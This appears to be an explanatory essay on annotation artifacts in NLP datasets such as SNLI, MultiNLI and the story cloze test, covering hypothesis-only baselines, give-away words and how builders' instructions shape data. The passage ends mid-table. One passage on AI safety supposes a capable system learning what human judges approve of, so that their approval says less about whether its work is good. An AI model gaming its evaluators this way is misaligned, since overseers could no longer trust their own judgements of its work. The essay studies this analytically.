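# Annotation artifacts as evidence that models learn the habits of dataset builders

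## Annotation artifacts and the people who build datasets

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer because of how people made the data, not because of what the task is about. The best-known cases come from collections of sentence pairs, where the word "sleeping" in the second sentence was a good sign that it contradicted the first, even though sleep has no logical connection to contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) suggests this happened because the writers needed false descriptions of scenes in which somebody was doing something, and sleeping is incompatible with almost any activity.

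### Training and held-out tests

In supervised training, a model receives many inputs, each paired with its right answer (the label), and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. A model could do this by memorising the answers, so developers hold back part of the data as a test set and score the model only on that part. They usually split the data at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process generated both.

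Testing on a random split can expose memorising, but not a rule that happens to work on everything generated by the process that produced the dataset. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so nothing in the data indicated whether the network was meant to use shape or position. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned positions.

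If the same people write the training and test examples under the same instructions, a phrase that gives away the label in one set also gives it away in the other, so a model that has learned the phrase scores higher on the test. The group of writers is often small. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 84 people wrote the 5,457 examples in OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and that a few of them wrote most of it. A random split puts examples by these few writers in both the training and test sets.

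### Natural language inference and how two datasets came about

Much of the research on artifacts concerns natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In an example from Gururangan and colleagues, the premise describes a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, which follows by counting. The neutral hypothesis is that she is selling the sticks to help support her family, which the premise leaves open. The contradictory hypothesis is that she takes no money for her sticks, which would mean she is not selling them.

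In natural language inference, a label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) write in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that an interesting inference should depend on both. It therefore caused some alarm when simple classifiers labelled about two thirds of one leading dataset correctly from the hypothesis alone.

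That dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Researchers liked NLI as a test of language understanding because it requires many other skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or what "every" covers. But the hand-labelled collections from the field's main series of challenges held fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few for training neural networks. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI to fix this, with 570,152 sentence pairs.

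About 2,500 crowdworkers, paid per item through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, wrote the examples. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. These three kinds of caption became the three labels, so the dataset is almost perfectly balanced, and the majority-class baseline (the score for always giving the most common label) is only about 34%.

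Treating two sentences as captions of a single photo mostly settles whether they describe the same event. Without a photo, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" could report one event, in which case they contradict each other, or two, in which case they are compatible. The designers also monitored how people worked and expanded a page of frequently asked questions during the collection. It warned workers against reusing one sentence for many different captions, which a few had done.

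The team then had roughly a tenth of the pairs labelled again. Four more workers judged each of these pairs, and the gold label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, counting the original writer. The gold label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of cases, and in another 2% no label got three votes. The test set and the development set, which developers use for tuning, each received 10,000 of the relabelled pairs. No caption appears in more than one part of the data, but sentences by the same worker could appear in both the training and test sets.

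Two years later, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a successor, MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs. Captions describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences, and MultiNLI was meant to cover more of English. Its premises come from ten genres, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. The writing protocol barely changed. For each premise, one of 387 hired workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The prompt had five versions to suit the genres.

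MultiNLI has two test sets. The "matched" set uses the same five genres as the training data, and the "mismatched" set uses five genres absent from it. The mismatched set is harder only in that its premises come from unfamiliar sources. The same hired group wrote its hypotheses in response to the same three requests, so a habit of the writers would appear in both the training data and the mismatched set.

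### Artifacts and their neighbours

Gururangan and colleagues conjectured that the framing of the writing task shaped what workers wrote, and they called the resulting patterns "annotation artifacts". SNLI's labels are balanced, so if a word has no bearing on the label, about a third of the hypotheses containing it should be contradictions. In the portion of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak analysed in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were 93% of those containing "Nobody".

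Artifacts don't make the labels wrong. A man who is inspecting a uniform is not asleep, and careful relabellers would agree. Gururangan and colleagues also say that artifacts leave every example correct and that the fault lies in the distribution, which has too many contradictions of one kind. Wrong labels are a separate and common problem. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query, reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly sampled tasks from one such benchmark. Relabelling can fix those errors, but it can't fix the overuse of "sleeping" in contradictions, because those examples are already labelled correctly.

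An artifact is also different from a memorised test item. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a recent Chinese model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out programming test problems that its input did not contain, including the original typo "examble". Such recall helps only with the memorised problems, whereas an artifact also helps with new examples, provided the same sort of people write them under the same instructions.

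Social stereotypes resemble annotation artifacts, and the two can overlap. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, found that when an SNLI caption mentioned women, the workers' sentences were disproportionately likely to contain "gossip". This stereotype links a word to a social group, whereas an artifact links a word to a label. The researchers also noticed that gender stereotypes looked especially strong among the neutral hypotheses, perhaps because asking workers for something that might be true invites stereotypes. A stereotyped word that appears disproportionately under one label will predict that label, which makes it an artifact too.

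Shortcuts are a broader concept, which Geirhos and colleagues define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and misses a cow on a beach. Shortcuts are rules that a model has learned, and many don't depend on artifacts, which are properties of the data. The cow classifier, for example, relies on the fact that cows really do stand on grass. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays is harder to classify. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used each hospital's rate of pneumonia to guess the diagnosis. The difference in rates was real, but it became useful to the model because someone chose to pool the hospitals' scans. Researchers still disagree about which of these correlations should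 be called spurious.

### Who builds a dataset

A dataset builder is anyone whose decisions shape a dataset. For SNLI, this means the Stanford researchers, the 2,500 workers, and arguably the people who had earlier captioned the photographs.

The people who build a dataset write the instructions, write the text, select and filter the sources, and assign the labels. A single example in the instructions can have a large effect. SNLI's instructions used one about dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" later ranked among the words most typical of its entailed hypotheses. Whoever writes the text usually works fast. When selecting sources, Williams and colleagues dropped very short sentences, mathematical formulae and bibliographic references. For most of SNLI, the label depended only on which box the worker typed the sentence into. In MultiNLI's relabelling round, the researchers labelled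 one percent of the examples themselves and paid a dollar each time a worker's choice matched theirs. This was a sensible check on carelessness, but it also gave workers a small incentive to see the three categories as the researchers did.

Poliak and colleagues sort NLI datasets by how they were built. SNLI and MultiNLI are "elicited", because people were asked to write the hypotheses. In "judged" datasets, a program or a rule pairs up the sentences and people only label them. In "recast" datasets, a program converts material from an older task, for instance by replacing a pronoun once with the right noun and once with the wrong one. Human work enters these datasets mainly through the older task. Every method involves builders, but some leave them less room for habits of phrasing.

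Artifacts also appear when language models write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak found them after giving SNLI's instructions, almost word for word, to several models, including GPT-4. A language model used this way is a dataset builder, and its habits deserve the same scrutiny as a human writer's.

Published information about dataset builders is patchy. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers stated how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%. SNLI is unusually well documented, which helps to explain why so much research on artifacts starts there. For many other datasets, a researcher who finds a suspicious pattern has no instructions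 to compare it with.

### Three readings of the evidence

Suppose that a model does well on a dataset partly by means of its builders' habits. What has it learned about the builders?

One reason annotation artifacts matter is AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the design of very capable AI systems, describes the risks of systems that model people. For example, if a system has learned what human judges approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that its work is good. The essay notes that even highly abstract tasks, such as solving puzzles, contain information about whoever designed the puzzles, so training systems on tasks that seem unrelated to people may not avoid these risks. Annotation artifacts are the best-studied example of such information. There are at least three interpretations of how much a learner picks up from it, each a stronger claim than the last.

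On the regularity reading, the model uses patterns that the builders' habits caused, but it represents nothing about the builders themselves. For example, it links "sitting on a couch" with contradiction because a person once needed a false caption about running dogs. If a faulty computer program had produced the same pattern, the model would have come out the same.

On the source reading, the model also carries information about who wrote an example, under which instruction, and for which dataset. Such a model could tell one worker's contradictions from another's, or an SNLI hypothesis from a MultiNLI one, and might adjust its answers accordingly. It would not need any concept of what a worker is to do this.

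The builder reading is a stronger claim. It holds that the model represents a builder with methods and purposes, and predicts from that representation. For example, someone needed a false caption quickly and chose an activity that rules out running. Such a model could anticipate tricks that were absent from its training data, because it would represent why the writer needed a trick. The idea has serious precedent in research on language models, though not in research on artifacts. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have produced the text so far, including that agent's beliefs and goals. It is a separate question whether a classifier does anything similar when it learns to associate sleeping people with contradiction, and the answer may well differ between a small classifier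 trained only on SNLI and a large language model trained on much of the internet.

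## Predicting the label from part of the input

A model can learn about dataset builders only from the traces they leave in the data, so researchers first need to know whether a dataset contains any. They usually check with a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of what the task is supposed to require. In NLI, the model normally receives the hypothesis without the premise.

*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives an example of why a model given only the hypothesis should fail. For the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool," the label is entailment if the premise has two boys swimming in the pool, neutral if it has two girls playing basketball, and contradiction if it has two women swimming in the pool. The hypothesis is the same in all three cases, so the model has no basis for choosing a label.

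### Running the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) sets out the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, deletes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and scores it on the reduced test set. The new model is needed to find out what a model could learn from the dataset. Deleting the premise only at test time, for a model trained on both sentences, instead shows what that particular model relies on.

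A hypothesis-only score means little without the majority-class baseline for comparison. Entailment is the most common label in SNLI's test set, with 3,368 of the 9,824 examples that have a gold label, so always answering "entailment" scores 34.3%. SICK, a smaller dataset that also describes everyday scenes, is 56.7% neutral, so a hypothesis-only score of 57% there would not be evidence that the hypothesis alone helps predict the label.

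Tsuchiya used one of the simplest classifiers available, Naive Bayes. For each label y, it computes

P(y) × P(word 1 | y) × P(word 2 | y) × …

where P(y) is the label's share of the training examples and P(word | y) is how common the word is in hypotheses with that label. The classifier outputs the label with the largest product. It ignores word order and, in this case, had no premise to look at, but it labelled 63.3% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly. On SICK it answered "neutral" almost every time and scored 56.7%, the same as the majority-class baseline.

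Three groups published this result for SNLI in 2018, and Poliak and colleagues also cite a course project that had found it independently. The accuracy depends on the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0%, Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% with a neural network, and in 2025 Proebsting and Poliak got 72% with BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. A partial-input score is therefore a minimum, since a better classifier may find patterns that a simpler one missed.

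### Give-away words

A high score shows that a pattern exists but not what it is, as Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, point out in their survey of weaknesses in NLI data. The simplest follow-up is to count words. Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word gives away a label with a conditional probability:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

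Of 108 SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping", about 95 were contradictions, so p(contradiction | sleeping) is 0.88, compared with about 0.33 for an uninformative word.

Small counts can produce extreme scores. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction on 52 occurrences, but 0.93 when Proebsting and Poliak counted 592. "Opposing" scored 1.00 for entailment on five occurrences. Partly for this reason, both teams set a minimum score and rank the words above it by frequency.

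A word's frequency also limits how much it can help a classifier. "Sleeping" is the most frequent of the words that strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI, yet only about 3% of the contradictions contain it. A hypothesis-only classifier therefore has to combine many such words. When Proebsting and Poliak restricted Naive Bayes to the ten most informative words, it barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI.

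Language models wrote more repetitively than crowdworkers. Roughly a third of the contradictions that Proebsting and Poliak generated with GPT-4 contained the word "swimming". Ten words were enough to predict the label with more than 60% accuracy on each of their datasets from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and BERT reached between 86% and 96% when given only the hypotheses.

### Telltale words and lengths

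Gururangan and colleagues ran the most influential of the 2018 studies. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, nearly double the majority-class baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against majority-class baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. The unfamiliar genres in the mismatched set thus lowered its score by less than two points, which makes sense if its clues come from the workers who wrote the hypotheses, since the same workers wrote both sets. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

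To find the clues, the team used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The PMI is zero if the word and label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than they would if unrelated. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(word) turns it into p(label | word) / p(label). When the labels are balanced, p(label) is the same for every label, so PMI ranks words in the same order as the give-away score.

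The practical difference is that Gururangan and colleagues first added 100 to every count, which is called smoothing. This lowers the score for "opposing" from 5/5 to 105/305, or 0.34, which is barely above the uninformative level. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in Proebsting and Poliak's count, about 1,467 of them in contradictions, and smoothing lowers its score only from 0.84 to 0.77. The smoothed measure therefore picks out words that are both frequent and concentrated in one label.

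The words at the top of the list suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI often contain generic terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", probably because replacing "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something broader is a quick way to write a sentence that must be true. "At least" is also safe because it turns an exact number into a minimum. Neutral hypotheses often contain adjectives and superlatives like "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", which add a plausible detail that the premise doesn't settle. They also tend to give reasons and purposes, often introduced by "because".

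Contradictions tend to contain negations, especially "nobody" and "no", and words that rule out what the premise probably described. "Naked", for example, contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" is another such word, apparently because so many of the original photographs showed dogs.

Some of these habits may come from the example in SNLI's instructions, which rewrote a caption about two running dogs as "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral, and pets on a couch for contradiction. "Couch" became a strong give-away for contradiction in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but they had no comparison group that had seen a different one, and people might well have written about animals and couches anyway. The data from language models provide some indirect support for priming. When Proebsting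 and Poliak gave the models nearly the same instructions, "There" became a give-away for entailment in the data from GPT-4 and Mistral, and "catch" became one for neutral in Llama's. But "There" was not a give-away in the human-written SNLI, so the models may copy an example more literally than people do.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. This is probably because workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, whereas neutral hypotheses add something to it. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

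### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then used the fastText classifier to divide each test set into Easy examples, which it had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had not. They retrained three leading NLI models, all of which took both sentences as input, and scored them on each subset. The best model, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy subset and 72.7% on the Hard one. The gap between the subsets was slightly larger for the other two models. On MultiNLI's matched set, DIIN scored 87.6% on the Easy subset and 64.1% on the Hard one.

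Gururangan and colleagues concluded that these models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated the models. The second conclusion is well founded, but the accuracy gap alone doesn't establish the first, because Easy examples could also be easier for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. DIIN must also have used the premise, since it got nearly three quarters of the Hard examples right, and those are by definition the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

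The Easy subset also includes examples that the classifier labeled correctly by chance. Suppose, as a simplification, that some hypotheses give their label away completely and the classifier guesses among three labels on the rest. It would score 67% if only about half of the hypotheses gave their label away, with the other 17 points or so coming from lucky guesses. On that assumption, about a quarter of the Easy examples contain no useful clue. The common summary that two thirds of SNLI can be solved without the premise describes the score correctly but overstates how many hypotheses give their label away.

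The gap has narrowed in later models but has not closed. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on hypotheses from SNLI. It scored 96.3% on 276 Easy hypotheses and 85.6% on 285 Hard ones.

"Hard" examples can still contain artifacts. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no" because the word gives them away, "no" then predicts that an example is entailed or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Ignatev and colleagues tested for another kind of clue with a program that ranks hypotheses by how much wording they share with the premise. The program did slightly better on their Hard sample (44.6%) than on their Easy one (39.1%), but with so few examples the difference could easily be chance.

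Tsuchiya independently made the same kind of split with Naive Bayes, and one of his neural models dropped from 90.1% to 65.6%. *HypoNLI* (2020) instead counts an example as hard only if its give-away patterns suggest a wrong label. This excludes hypotheses that don't suggest any particular label, so a low score on this version is better evidence that a pattern misled the model.

### Ten datasets compared

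Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only neural network on ten NLI datasets to see how widespread the problem was. The table groups the datasets as elicited, judged or recast and gives test-set scores for all but MultiNLI. The MultiNLI scores are for the matched development set because the test labels were not public.

| Type | Dataset | Approximate size | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only | Majority class |
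|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | Written by crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI | 425,000 | Written by hired workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | Generated automatically | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | Existing sentences rewritten by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% |
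| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | Templates about participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | Premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the majority-class baseline on six datasets and matched it on the other four, where it had learned to always give the most common label. The gain was by far the largest on SNLI, which fits the idea that people leave the most artifacts when they write the text themselves. Tsuchiya suspected the same when he compared SNLI with SICK. Both datasets draw on the same collection of photo captions, but workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while rules generated SICK's sentences.

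The four datasets on which the model failed are also the four smallest, and a network trained on a few thousand examples may miss a pattern that it would learn from half a million. There is some independent evidence that MPE's hypotheses are less revealing, since even its most skewed words mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.7. This is more doubtful for SICK, because earlier work by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier, which Gururangan and colleagues cite, found that features such as negation and word overlap strongly predicted its labels.

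FN+ has an artifact that came from its builders' choice to replace words automatically, rather than from anyone's writing style. They made each hypothesis by replacing a word in the premise with a possible paraphrase, and crowdworkers judged whether the meaning was preserved. Bad replacements often also made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues inspected samples of the model's correct answers by hand. In these samples, 88% of the hypotheses it had labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had labeled not entailed. The model could therefore do well by detecting ungrammatical sentences.

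### Knowledge of the world

SPR is the hardest of the six successes to interpret. Its hypotheses come from an older project on the roles that people and things play in events. Annotators in that project judged, for instance, whether a participant was aware of what was happening, and a program put their judgements into templates such as "X was sentient." The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result (80.6%) for models that were also given the premise.

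The model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient." Knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not is enough to get both right, without the premise or any quirk of the dataset. The model failed on hypotheses about "Some" or "Each side", which don't specify what sort of thing the participant is. Poliak and colleagues regard this reliance on word meaning as a different category of bias, and "not strictly wrong" as language understanding.

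A score above the majority-class baseline proves that the visible part of the input carries information about the label, but not that the information comes from a dataset builder's habit. The words behind the score often help to decide whether it does. Unlike the scores for "experts" and "sentient", the score for "sleeping" has to be explained by how people wrote SNLI, because no general fact about sleep makes a sentence about it false.

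Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a more systematic way to separate what a model already knew from what it learned from regularities in the test. They study tests with questions about images or videos, and their partial-input baseline is a language model that sees only the questions. They score this model before training it on the test. Then they train it on most of the questions and score it on the rest, rotating which questions they hold out until they have scored it on all of them. The first score reflects prior knowledge, and the increase reflects the regularities.

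On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, the score rose by 17.9 points. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2", a pattern that a model can learn only from the test itself. On MMMU, which draws heavily on specialist knowledge, the score fell by 0.7 points, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Success on MMMU without the images thus seems to come mostly from prior knowledge. The method can't resolve small differences, because the score rose by 5.4 points even on MMStar, which its designers had filtered to make the images necessary.

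For SPR, the equivalent experiment would be to ask a language model that has never trained on the dataset whether experts are sentient. A current model would very probably answer correctly, which would favour the world-knowledge explanation. It would be much more surprising if a model that had never seen SNLI predicted that a sentence about sleeping is probably a contradiction.

### Patterns that need both sentences

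A partial-input model's failure is even less informative than its success. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by building datasets that are trivial to solve with the full input but on which a partial-input model fails. In their first construction, they copy each SNLI hypothesis three times, once for each label, and replace the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different labels and can't beat chance, while a model that also gets the premise can read the label directly from it.

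A premise-only baseline would catch this, so their second construction hides the label from both. They use six code words, of which A, C and E appear only in premises and B, D and F only in hypotheses. The combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
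| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label exactly once. If a dataset contains only these nine combinations, in equal numbers, p(label | word) is one third for every word and every label, so no classifier that sees only one side can do better than chance. But a model that sees both sides can score 100% by memorising the nine cells, without understanding anything.

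Such a dataset is unlikely to be built by accident, so Feng and colleagues looked for milder cases in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both sentences. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, which is about 15% fewer errors than with the hypothesis alone.

In one of these examples, the premise describes a young boy who is "smiling at the camera", and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model wrongly answered "entailment", but given the word "camera" it correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples included other children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable here, since people tend to smile when they face a camera, but "camera"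 doesn't contradict "crying". A standard hypothesis-only baseline could not have found the connection.

Dataset builders still cite models' poor performance on part of the input as evidence that their data is clean. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui et al., 2026) introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.2 wrote it under instructions that banned many known give-aways, and native speakers then checked it. Two language models given only the hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Chomphooyod and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

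This inference has two problems besides the general one. First, the team prompted existing models instead of training new ones on the hypotheses, so the models had no chance to learn the dataset's patterns. Second, the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each label and are lower when a model overuses one answer. With three balanced labels, always answering "neutral" would be right a third of the time but have an average F1 of only about 17%. A score below 33% could simply mean that the models tended to give the same answer when they had no premise.

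The same paper reports a pattern that no hypothesis-only test could detect. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried a rule that labels pairs by how many words the premise and hypothesis share, assigning entailment to those with the most overlap, contradiction to those in the middle and neutral to those with the least. The rule scored 54.1% on the 1,443 examples of the normal set and 39.7% on the hard set, which consists of examples that GPT-5.2 rewrote after they failed an automatic filter.

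## How builders' decisions enter the data

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains a pattern, but not which decision caused it. The workers who wrote SNLI's contradictions all had the same assignment and example, so a pattern in their sentences could come from their own style, the assignment or the example. Separating these causes requires a dataset in which one of them stays constant while another varies, as in one collection of short stories.

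### Two endings by one writer

The story cloze task tests common sense. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. In one story, John likes a girl at work and acts silly to get her attention. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him more. In the right ending, the girl finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

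The designers tried hard to rule out shortcuts. Crowdworkers had written 49,255 five-sentence stories. For some of these, other workers saw only the first four sentences and wrote two new endings, one right and one wrong. Each ending had to involve a character from the story and make sense on its own. Another group rated the story with each ending for coherence, and the designers discarded pairs whose ratings didn't match the right and wrong labels. They also tested nine simple baselines, and all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

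Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) found in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that style still revealed many of the answers. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on single endings without the stories. Its features were the number of words, four-character strings, and sequences of up to five words in which a part-of-speech tag replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. It labelled 64.5% of the test endings correctly. When it chose between a story's two endings by picking the one it rated more likely to be right, it scored 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best published result.

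The same person wrote both endings in each pair, which is why this result points to the assignment and not to personal style. Suppose that some writers like long sentences and others like exclamation marks. Every writer contributed as many right endings as wrong ones, so knowing who wrote an ending doesn't help to guess its label. A feature that depends only on the writer must then be equally common under both labels:

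P(feature | right) = Σ P(feature | writer) × P(writer | right) = Σ P(feature | writer) × P(writer | wrong) = P(feature | wrong)

where the sums run over all the writers. The same argument rules out the topic of the story, because both endings complete the same four sentences. A feature can separate right endings from wrong ones only if people write differently when they are trying to write a bad ending.

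Wrong story endings more often started with a name and finished with a noun, while right endings more often finished with a past-tense verb and contained "and" or an adjective. Wrong endings were also slightly shorter, with an average of 8.47 words against 8.75. An ending doesn't need any of these properties to be wrong. Some other differences may be harder to avoid. For example, "hates" was more common in wrong endings, perhaps because sudden hostility is an easy way to spoil a friendly story.

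Part of the rise from 64.5% to 72.4% comes from having two noisy scores instead of one. If the scores for right and wrong endings formed two bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair were independent, 64.5% on single endings would correspond to about 70% on pairs. The remaining two points or so could come from cancelling out habits that a writer brings to both endings, but the difference is too small to be sure.

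Schwartz and colleagues suggest that different assignments put writers in different states of mind. They note that the writers of wrong endings used fewer pronouns and more negative words, as liars do. But they present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their experiment shows only that the style changed with the assignment.

The classifier could also tell the new right endings from the endings of the original stories with 68.5% accuracy, although both are good endings. The original endings were longer, at 11 words on average, and had more exclamation marks. Different people wrote the two kinds, so this comparison isolates the effect of the writing task less well. Still, all the writers were Mechanical Turk workers, and finishing one's own story is a different task from finishing a stranger's. The official training data contained only original endings, so the test included a style of ending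 that was absent from that data.

Better instructions may prevent some of this. COPA is an older test of common sense. One of its questions is whether "I put my plate in the sink" goes with "I finished eating" or "I skipped dinner". Its designers told the writers to be as brief as possible and avoid proper names and slang. The style classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to chance, but the test's 1,000 examples may be too few to reveal a weak pattern.

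### Examples in the instructions

Most writing assignments come with examples, and writers may imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for signs of this in 14 benchmarks, mostly for question answering. The instructions for each task contained 8.4 examples on average. The researchers identified the most common phrasing of two or more words in these examples, merged close variants, and searched the collected data for the same phrasing. On average, it appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items that crowdworkers wrote.

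The averages conceal large differences, as these five benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Dominant wording | Share of instruction examples | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (questions about duration) | "How long" with a verb such as "did" | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many" field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% |
| HotpotQA | "Which" or "What" with a verb such as "is", sometimes after "In", "Of" or "From" | 87.5% | 54.2% |
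| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 60% |
| MultiRC | "What" with a verb such as "is" | 14.3% | 41.5% |

One objection is that some wordings are natural for the task, so people asking about a duration will often write "how long" whether or not they have seen an example. Parmar and colleagues reply that workers could have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration of", and that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant wordings, each matching that benchmark's own instructions.

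This reply only partly answers the objection. The designer who wrote the examples may have chosen natural wording that the workers would have used anyway. "What is" and "What did" are among the most ordinary ways to begin an English question. In MultiRC, only one of the seven instruction examples began this way, so the instructions can hardly explain why about 40% of the items did.

In a small experiment, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for MC-TACO and Quoref, following instructions either with or without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the MC-TACO duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. "What is the name" appeared in 32% of the Quoref questions with examples and 8% without. When the instructions included examples, the number of different wordings fell from ten to four for the duration questions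 and from nine to five for Quoref.

The objection is therefore about half right for duration questions, since people used "how long" fairly often without prompting. It is much weaker for Quoref, where the examples quadrupled the use of one phrase. Ten students are a small sample and not typical crowdworkers, but researchers have no such comparison for SNLI's example about two dogs.

A give-away word like "sleeping" indicates which answer is right, whereas a wording like "how long" narrows the test. A benchmark meant to cover reasoning about time ends up testing mainly one form of question, and a model can do well on it without being able to handle the others.

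Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on scores by training models on seven of the benchmarks and comparing the models' F1 scores on items with and without the dominant wording. They used two sizes of T5, a 2019 language model, for every benchmark except DROP, which needed a specialised model that came in only one size. The averages below leave out DROP so that they cover the same six benchmarks for both sizes of T5.

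| Training items | Model | Test items with the dominant wording | Other test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the dominant wording | T5-base | 52.6 | 44.0 |
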